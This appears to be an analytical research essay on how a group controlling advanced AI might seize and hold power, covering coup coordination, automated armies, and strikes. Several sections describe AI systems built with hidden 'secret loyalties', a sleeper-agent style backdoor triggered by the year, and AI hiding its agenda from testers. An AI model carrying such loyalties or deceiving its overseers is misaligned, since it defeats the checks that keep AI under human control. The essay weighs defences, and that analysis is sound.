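In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on data about 471 attempts to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. He concludes that a coup is more like a coordination game than a battle or an election. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in a coordination game, everybody has a reason to do what others are doing. Officers on both sides want to avoid a civil war, but they can't easily tell who is winning,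 and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses that choosing the wrong side is dangerous. They therefore tend to support whoever they expect other officers to support, even if they would prefer the other side to win.

Suppose, for example, that a commander likes the government but fears ending up on the losing side. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for the commander.

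| The commander's choice | The government survives | The plotters win |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the government | 2 | −5 |
| Stay in barracks | 1 | 0 |
| Join the plotters | −5 | 1 |

If the commander thinks the plotters will win with probability p, the three choices are worth, on average,

defend: 2(1 − p) − 5p = 2 − 7p

stay: 1(1 − p) + 0p = 1 − p

join: −5(1 − p) + 1p = −5 + 6p.

Defending the government is the commander's best option only if p is below 1/6 (about 17%), and joining the plotters is best only if p is above 6/7 (about 86%). In between, the commander stays in barracks. The plotters can therefore keep this commander from defending the government even if they are unlikely to win, as long as they seem to have a reasonable chance.

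Davidson argues on the podcast that a tenth of an army could be enough to carry out a coup if the other nine tenths did nothing. Most of those other soldiers might oppose the coup but not act, because they can't safely find out whether their colleagues oppose it too.

A sense of duty changes the result. Suppose the commander would be proud to have defended the government even if it fell, so that outcome is worth 0, and would be ashamed to have joined a successful coup or stood aside for it, so those outcomes are worth −3 each. Defending is then worth 2 − 2p, staying 1 − 4p and joining −5 + 2p, so defending is the best choice however likely the plotters are to win.

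In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) argues that Singh gives too little weight to such beliefs. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and the data begin in 1950, which leaves out important earlier coups in Germany and Japan. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders seemed ready to join them. After the emperor ordered the army to put the rebels down, nobody important could support them, because Japanese officers regarded his word as final.

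Orbach's criticism is convincing, and it suggests that a private group would find it harder to seize power than a general would. Singh found that coups led by senior officers are the most likely to succeed, partly because these officers have the connections to persuade others that the outcome is settled. The head of an AI company has no military rank and no claim on soldiers' obedience, so most commanders would start with a very low p.

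AI might help the group convince an army that its coup had already won. Forethought imagines an army in which nearly everyone takes strategic advice from the same AI system. Whoever controlled the system could have it send every officer that message at once. This would work only if the officers trusted the system more than they trusted each other, and a few phone calls might be enough to expose the lie.

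### Three ways to command an automated army

An autonomous weapon follows commands from whoever its designers built it to obey, or whoever has since taken control of it, whether or not a coup appears to be winning. Three of Forethought's four pathways to a coup with military AI depend on this.

**Flawed command structures.** The army might build its machines to follow one person's orders, even illegal ones. Today's weapons work whether or not their use is legal, and the person who fires them is responsible for the result. If the army kept this rule for robots that could replace soldiers, a president could order a coup and the robots would carry it out. Davidson thinks building them this way might even be lawful in the United States, because the president is commander-in-chief, although it would go against the intent of the Constitution.

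This route suits a president or a general much better than a company. A private group could use it only with the support of the person who commanded the machines.

An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve its owner but actually works for somebody else, most plausibly the head of the company that made it. The company could first build a secret loyalty into the AI it uses for its own research, which would pass the loyalty on to the systems it helped create, including those that later controlled weapons. The loyalty might therefore have been built in years before the army tested a weapon.

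Davidson describes a crude demonstration of this, in which Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Davidson thinks thorough testing would probably expose a hidden agenda in the models that existed at the time of the interview, but that much more capable systems could hide one far better.

A company that tried this would take a large risk, because somebody might invent a better test five years later and run it on an old copy of the model, or an employee might look through the training records. An army would also have hundreds of different AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, designed partly by other contractors with their own reviewers. Davidson doubts that even a very capable AI could be sure of controlling all of them.

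Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggests another deterrent. If a company's AI can hide its loyalties from everyone else, the company should worry that the AI is deceiving it too. Davidson replies that the company could keep some tests private and never train the AI to pass them. That would reassure the company somewhat, but a careful executive might still hesitate to give an army to a system trained to deceive.

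The group could hack the army's machines, disable some and use the rest. Forethought thinks this would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the equipment, because the designs might share weaknesses. An August 2026 investigation by METR and a December 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute show that the best AI systems are already very good at breaking into computer networks, though neither involved a military network.

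### How far armies have automated

None of the three routes is possible until the army has machines that can fight without soldiers. As of late 2026, no large army appears to have replaced a substantial share of its troops with such machines, and manufacturers have built far too few humanoid robots for any army to have done so with those.

Drones have gone furthest towards operating without people. In Ukraine, some attack drones can fly the last few hundred metres on their own once a pilot has chosen the target, but people still arm and launch them and decide where to send them. An intruder who took over such a drone would have a weapon for a few minutes, but would need the crew's help to use it again.

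The United States has found it hard to buy autonomous weapons quickly. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Major American weapons programmes are much slower, taking almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version, according to a 2025 report by Congress's auditors.

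A group that waits for the state's machines might therefore have to keep its AI lead for years. Selling the army better designs could shorten the wait, as could a war or the fear of one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons suggests that some officials already want fewer limits on them.

A group could use autonomous units to seize power before the army was fully automated. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The first autonomous units are therefore the most important to secure, particularly any stationed near the capital.

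### Would 10,000 drones be enough?

Davidson's guess of 10,000 drones is based on the same history. It assumes the drones would surprise the government, a few symbolic targets would be enough, and most of the army would do nothing. If any of these assumptions is wrong, 10,000 is probably too few.

Small drones can stay in the air for only a short time. If each flies for half an hour and then takes an hour and a half to recharge, only a quarter of them can be in the air at once:

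10,000 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 2,500.

A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so this is roughly one drone per soldier in a few battalions. But a soldier can also arrest a minister, guard a door all night and talk a hesitant colonel into cooperating.

About 8,600 soldiers took part in Turkey's coup attempt of July 2016, by the army's count, with dozens of tanks, helicopters and fighter planes. They took over a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as plotters should under Singh's theory. But President Erdoğan remained free and spoke to the public through a mobile phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup collapsed. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can't expect to control what people hear.

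The drones might not last long in a real fight either. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Soldiers might also assume that an unexplained drone attack on their capital came from a foreign enemy, which would give them a strong reason to fight back. It is therefore less safe to assume that troops would stand aside for a company's drones than for a general's battalions.

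The number could still be about right for a small country, or for a coup that part of the army supported. Drones that simply follow instructions would also fire on crowds if ordered to. Davidson points out that human soldiers are very reluctant to fire on crowds of their own citizens, and that plotters know this.

Even if a coup needed 100,000 drones, a producer as large as Ukraine's whole industry could make them in 18 days, so raising the estimate adds little manufacturing delay. The group would find it harder to make the rest of the army stand aside, and building more drones would solve only part of that problem.

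### Civilian machines that companies control

Private companies already own and remotely run some of the assets that armies depend on. The best example is Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on another satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. Starlink terminals arrived within days, and the army soon relied on them to communicate and fly drones.

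Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gave the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, unusual influence over the war with Russia. In September 2022 Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that it could attack Russian ships, and Musk refused. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in part of Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In early 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to shut out terminals that Russian troops were using, which disrupted Russian communications.

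Musk's power was a veto, because a company that runs a network can stop an army from doing something but can't order it to do anything. Ukraine also had little legal power over an American company. The American government, by contrast, could send officials to SpaceX's offices and ground stations, and its armed forces have other ways to communicate.

A veto over a communications network could still help a coup at home. If commanders can't reach each other, they can't learn that most of their colleagues oppose the plotters, so more of them may stay in barracks. SpaceX now owns xAI, so one company already has both a major AI developer and a network that armies need. This shows that a private group could hold both without building either in order to misuse it, but it is not evidence that anyone at SpaceX plans to do so.

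Vehicle makers have similar control. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and updated their software remotely. In 2025 Oslo's public transport operator tested electric buses made by the Chinese company Yutong and found that Yutong could access their power controls remotely and could, in theory, stop them. In 2022 Russian troops stole about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Ukraine. Some of it was taken as far as Chechnya, where the thieves found that it had been locked remotely.

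These examples mostly involve stopping a machine, which is much easier than making it do something useful. Humanoid robots are more worrying because new software could give them new jobs. Whoever controlled the updates at AgiBot and Unitree could reach most new humanoids. But the robots are scattered among thousands of owners and need frequent recharging, so they would be a poor army today. A few million capable robots in factories and warehouses would be much more dangerous.

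### Access is not lasting control

Someone who breaks into a machine can use it only until its owner disconnects it, restores its software or takes out the battery. The 2022 attack on satellite modems worked, but Ukraine's army kept fighting because it found a replacement. An intruder who wants to command machines rather than just disable them has to keep the owner out for as long as they are needed. Somebody also has to supply the machines with electricity, ammunition and repairs.

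People are harder to control through computers than machines are. An order from a stolen account works only while the people who receive it believe it, and they may check it with their commander in person. A soldier who discovers the deception will probably stop obeying and warn others.

A secret loyalty could last longer than a break-in. If the army noticed a problem and asked the manufacturer to fix the software, the people fixing it might be part of the plot. The army would then need another supplier, or its own engineers, if they understood the machines well enough to replace the software.

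However, a coup may need only a short period of control. A group that held the capital's defences for one night could convince everyone else that it had won. Staying in power would require much more, including a working economy, but by then the elected government might be gone. The need for lasting control therefore protects less against a sudden seizure than against a long occupation.

### Which defences would work

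Manual overrides, such as the off-switches that Forethought proposes, are most useful against intrusion. An army could also store ammunition apart from its autonomous weapons and leave people in charge of handing it out. Both precautions slow an army down in a war, so generals may want to remove them when they feel threatened.

Buying from several suppliers limits how much of an army one company could control, but perhaps not enough. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of an army's autonomous weapons, and one of them has given its weapons a secret loyalty. That company controls 20% of the weapons, and Davidson thinks 10% could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The defence therefore depends on what the other 80% would do. If their designers programmed them to stop and wait whenever orders conflicted, they would leave the coup unopposed, like a commander who stays in barracks.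 Weapons that could recognise a coup and defend the elected government would be much better protection, but only if nobody could trick them into attacking it.

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders has probably been the strongest protection against coups in established democracies, and automation weakens it by replacing those soldiers with machines. Davidson thinks AI systems could eventually be more resistant to coups than people, because designers could train them to reject illegal orders and test them in far more situations than any soldier will face. Armies might object that a weapon that pauses to check whether an order is legal will lose to one that doesn't. Forethought suggests dividing control so that nobody can direct enough machines for a coup, which would help even if the machines were bad at judging the law.

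If two companies developed their AI systems independently, one system could help check the other for secret loyalties. If each had an independent 10% chance of being secretly loyal to its maker, the chance that both were would be 1%. But the examining system has to be good enough to find what the other is hiding, and a company with a large AI lead has no equal rival. Davidson notes that training a clean replacement from scratch would be very costly, and that few people would support it without evidence of a problem. An army that wants an independent check would have to arrange one while several companies still have systems of similar ability.

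## What must keep running after power is seized

A group that seizes power must then keep the country running. Successful coups usually take no more than 48 hours, according to Sharp and Jenkins's *The Anti-Coup*, but the plotters then need time to gain control of the ministries, the courts and the economy. Meanwhile, people or robots must generate electricity, deliver food, repair machines and police the streets. A group that seized power with the state's own robots, or with a few thousand drones, would have avoided most of the delay of building up industry before the coup. It could face a similar delay afterwards if people refused to work for it and it had too few machines to replace them.

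### Why rulers need other people

The best-known theory of this dependence comes from the political scientist Gene Sharp's *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990). Sharp argues that rulers have no power of their own, but draw it from six sources that all depend on the cooperation of the people they rule. The last column of the table is a rough judgement about very advanced AI, which Sharp did not consider.

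| Source of power | Meaning | Could machines supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People accept the ruler's right to command | Hardly |
| Human resources | People obey and help | Yes, with enough robots |
| Skills and knowledge | Those people can do what the ruler needs | Mostly |
| Intangible factors | Habits of obedience, or a shared ideology | Only by persuading people |
| Material resources | Property, money, transport and communications | Only if machines can run and repair them |
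| Sanctions | The ruler can punish people | Yes, with autonomous weapons |

Sharp argues that a ruler becomes an ordinary person if enough people withhold their help for long enough. The ruler can punish them only through police and soldiers, who can refuse too. Punishment also fails if people are willing to suffer it. Autonomous weapons could replace police and soldiers, but shooting electricians who refuse to work would not restore the electricity.

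Forethought warns that a new ruler could make strikes ineffective by replacing the strikers with AI workers, and could later replace even loyal supporters. This seems plausible for office work if the group has a large AI lead, but replacing physical workers would also require robots.

Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that Sharp makes refusal look too simple. Differences in pay, skill and ethnicity divide workers, and many of them gain something from a system they dislike. Technology also matters, since a community that can feed and shelter itself is better able to resist. Most people in modern cities can't, and they depend on the same power stations and lorries as their rulers, so the outcome of a general strike depends partly on which side runs out of supplies first.

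### Strikes against coups

The Kapp Putsch in Germany is the classic case of a strike that defeated a coup. On 13 March 1920, a paramilitary brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men occupied the government quarter in Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, as chancellor. The army would not fight the brigade, so the government fled and its Social Democratic ministers called a general strike. Up to 12 million workers joined, about 2,000 for every man in the brigade.

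Gas, water and electricity stopped in Berlin. The central bank refused to give Kapp money, and qualified people turned down posts in the new government. Kapp's side threatened strikers with death, but they stayed on strike, and Kapp stepped down on 17 March. The strike was probably the main reason, but the Berlin security police also demanded his resignation, and army commanders who had sympathised with the coup abandoned it.

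In two later cases that Sharp and Jenkins describe, refusal by soldiers mattered more than strikes by workers. When French generals rebelled in Algiers in April 1961, ten million workers in France went on strike, but only for an hour. Loyal pilots hindered the rebels more by flying two thirds of the transport planes out of Algeria, which made an airborne attack on Paris much harder. In Moscow in August 1991, most workers ignored the call for a general strike, and the coup collapsed after commanders refused to attack the Russian parliament. If the coup leaders had controlled autonomous planes and weapons through software, they would not have depended on pilots and commanders who could refuse.

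Strikes can also fail. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) refers to dozens of popular challenges to coups in recent decades, and the famous successes are not representative. When Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, tens of thousands of state workers immediately stopped work, according to The Diplomat's *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement From the Inside* (2024). The number eventually reached the hundreds of thousands, according to Frontier Myanmar's *I just want to cry*. About 90% of health workers reportedly joined in the first month, according to New Mandala.

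The strikers did not force the army from power, although it later lost large areas to armed opponents. The army had troops who would shoot and an income from gas exports, and it was willing to let hospitals and schools stop working. A group with autonomous weapons and its own electricity might stay in power in the same way.

### Self-sufficient AI

A group that controlled self-sufficient AI would be immune to strikes. Cotra's strict test for self-sufficiency, from a January 2026 post, is whether the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

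Cotra thinks such systems might exist within five years and are more likely than not to exist within ten. In the Asterisk conversation, Lee gives them less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that they never arrive. Much of the disagreement is about robots' bodies.

**Hands.** Lee thinks robot hands are nowhere near as good as human ones, which have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Cotra suspects that robots' "brains" hold them back more than their hands do, as was the case with self-driving cars, but would still like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance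 with bigger knobs.

**Repair.** Lee argues that a robot makes no commercial sense if a worn-out elbow motor sends it back to the factory every week, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee also notes that delivery robots from the company Starship seemed to work well six years earlier but still haven't spread everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs and thin profits. This is weaker evidence about a group that has seized power, because such a group could run its robots at a loss.

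Lee also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Cotra would extrapolate from the growth in production once robots were good enough. Suppose the world makes 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint forecasts, and output then doubles every year. By the end of 2036, it will have made

50,000 × (2^11 − 1) = 102 million.

That is Lee's lower figure, reached within Cotra's ten years. But the calculation assumes steady growth for a decade and robots good enough to count. It also assumes that the robots last, which could matter as much as how fast they are made. If each one broke beyond repair after a week, only about a million would be working at any time in 2036, even though factories were making 51 million a year.

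Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might instead invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some way, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

A group facing a strike could manage with much less than self-sufficiency. Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter that Cotra edits, later proposed a milestone called *adequacy*, which a sector reaches when its machines can produce anything at all without people. No major sector has reached it, so removing all the people from farming, for example, would still cut output to zero. But a group might need adequacy in only a few sectors. A power grid running at a tenth of its normal output could still supply army bases and some data centres.

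### How few people would be enough?

Cotra thinks an AI might need only thousands of people if it directed them through cameras and earpieces, while Lee put the number in the tens of millions. Part of the gap arose because Lee gave that figure before Cotra explained that millions of robots would work alongside the people. After that explanation, Lee still thought thousands would be too few, but was no longer sure whether the answer was millions or hundreds of millions.

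The rest of the gap depends on how much work the robots leave for people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If that number were 50 million and machines did 99% of the work, 500,000 people would still be needed. To get down to 5,000 people, machines would have to do 99.99% of it. Lee notes that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

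The remaining work is also spread across many places. Suppose the industries behind AI have 20,000 mines, substations and other sites, and each needs one person there at all times. With a 40-hour week, each post takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 people, so the total is 84,000, even if each person has little to do. Giving workers instructions through an earpiece wouldn't reduce this number, because each site would still need someone present. Robots that could travel between sites, or sites designed to run unattended, would reduce it.

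### Outlasting a strike or an embargo

A new ruler would have to keep essential services running only until the strikers gave in. The closest estimates of how many workers this takes come from pandemic research. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) examines which workers the United States could not do without in the first three months of a catastrophic outbreak. Its upper estimate is about 45 million, including everyone in farming and health care, compared with the roughly 55 million whom official orders classed as essential during COVID-19.

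If half of these workers went on strike, the group would have to replace 22.5 million people. It would need 15 million humanoids, assuming as before that each one works around the clock at half of human efficiency and so replaces 1.5 people. Denain and Rivière think the world would find it very hard to make more than that in a year, even by the end of 2030. A group that cared only about its own sites and supporters would need far fewer, but the country it ruled would be collapsing.

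Some workers would be missed much sooner than others. ALLFED, the research organisation behind the pandemic study, found that food, water, energy and telecommunications companies all worried about losing operators, technicians and drivers. Energy companies could reportedly run out of staff within weeks, because one infection can send a whole control-room shift into quarantine. A strike could remove the same staff in a day. AI might be able to take over much of the control-room work, since people do it largely through screens, but repairing a fallen power line would still need a person or a robot.

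Stocks would give the group some time. The figures below are rough and vary a great deal from place to place.

| Need | How long stocks typically last |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Almost no time on most grids; 1 to 3 days for a data centre with diesel generators |
| Clean water | A day or two in local tanks |
| Food | Days in shops, months in grain stores |
| Motor fuel | Days at filling stations, about a month in commercial storage |
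| Chips | Years, because those already installed keep working |

Electricity is the most urgent need, partly because water pumps, fuel pumps and cold stores all depend on it. A group could survive for only days without it. Chip production is the least urgent, although it is among the hardest parts of self-sufficiency. If a tenth of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 73% would still work after three years, so the group could survive for years without a chip plant.

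An embargo would harm the group more slowly than a strike would. The United States produces most of its own food and energy, so a group in control there would mainly lack imports such as Chinese robot parts. If 5% of its remaining robots broke beyond repair each month and it could not replace them, 54% would be left after a year. It could slow the decline by taking parts from broken robots or storing spares in advance.

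Policing would need workers every day, and nobody can stockpile their work. A disputed rule of thumb among military planners is that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police officers per 1,000 people. For 340 million Americans, that would be 6.8 million, roughly three times the country's current police and active-duty troops combined. AI surveillance might greatly reduce the number needed, and much of the population might not be hostile. Still, even if 10,000 drones could seize the capital, they probably couldn't control the whole country.

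### Making people work

Dictators get people to work through pay, fear and some public support, so they have never needed machines to do all the work. A group with an AI lead could try the same methods.

Fear can keep people at work even when they reject the ruler's authority. Frontier Myanmar interviewed a woman at the home affairs ministry who stayed in her job after the coup even though she was ashamed to. But Sharp argues that rulers need more than grudging obedience. During the revolt in Algiers, civil servants hid documents and pilots pretended that their planes had broken down. An AI system that watched every worker through a camera would make such tricks much harder, so the arrangement Cotra and Lee discuss could also be used to coerce workers.

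The group might also be able to buy cooperation, if it needed few people. Paying 100,000 key workers $1 million a year each would cost $100 billion, less than a seventh of what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. But the workers would have to trust the money to keep its value, and a central bank might refuse to cooperate, as Germany's did in 1920.

Public support is harder for a private group to get, because the head of an AI company would start with customers rather than the party, army or popular cause that most dictators start with. The group might win some people over by restoring services, sharing its wealth or ruling through a politician they already accepted.

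The group therefore doesn't need full automation to stay in power. Cotra similarly argues that AI systems could plausibly keep control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Strikes are probably most dangerous to a new ruler in the first days, when people still expect the coup to fail and the group has not yet organised pay and punishment. Sharp and Jenkins argue that a society that prepares to refuse to cooperate can also deter a coup, because plotters are less likely to try if they expect resistance.

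How long this protection lasts depends on how many people essential services still need. In Asterisk, Cotra proposes mapping everything that AI systems depend on, counting the people involved and tracking that number as it falls. A similar count for electricity, water and food would show how much a strike could still achieve. A ruler who needs millions of workers has to worry about what they will accept, but one who needs only a few thousand might be able to bribe or threaten them all.
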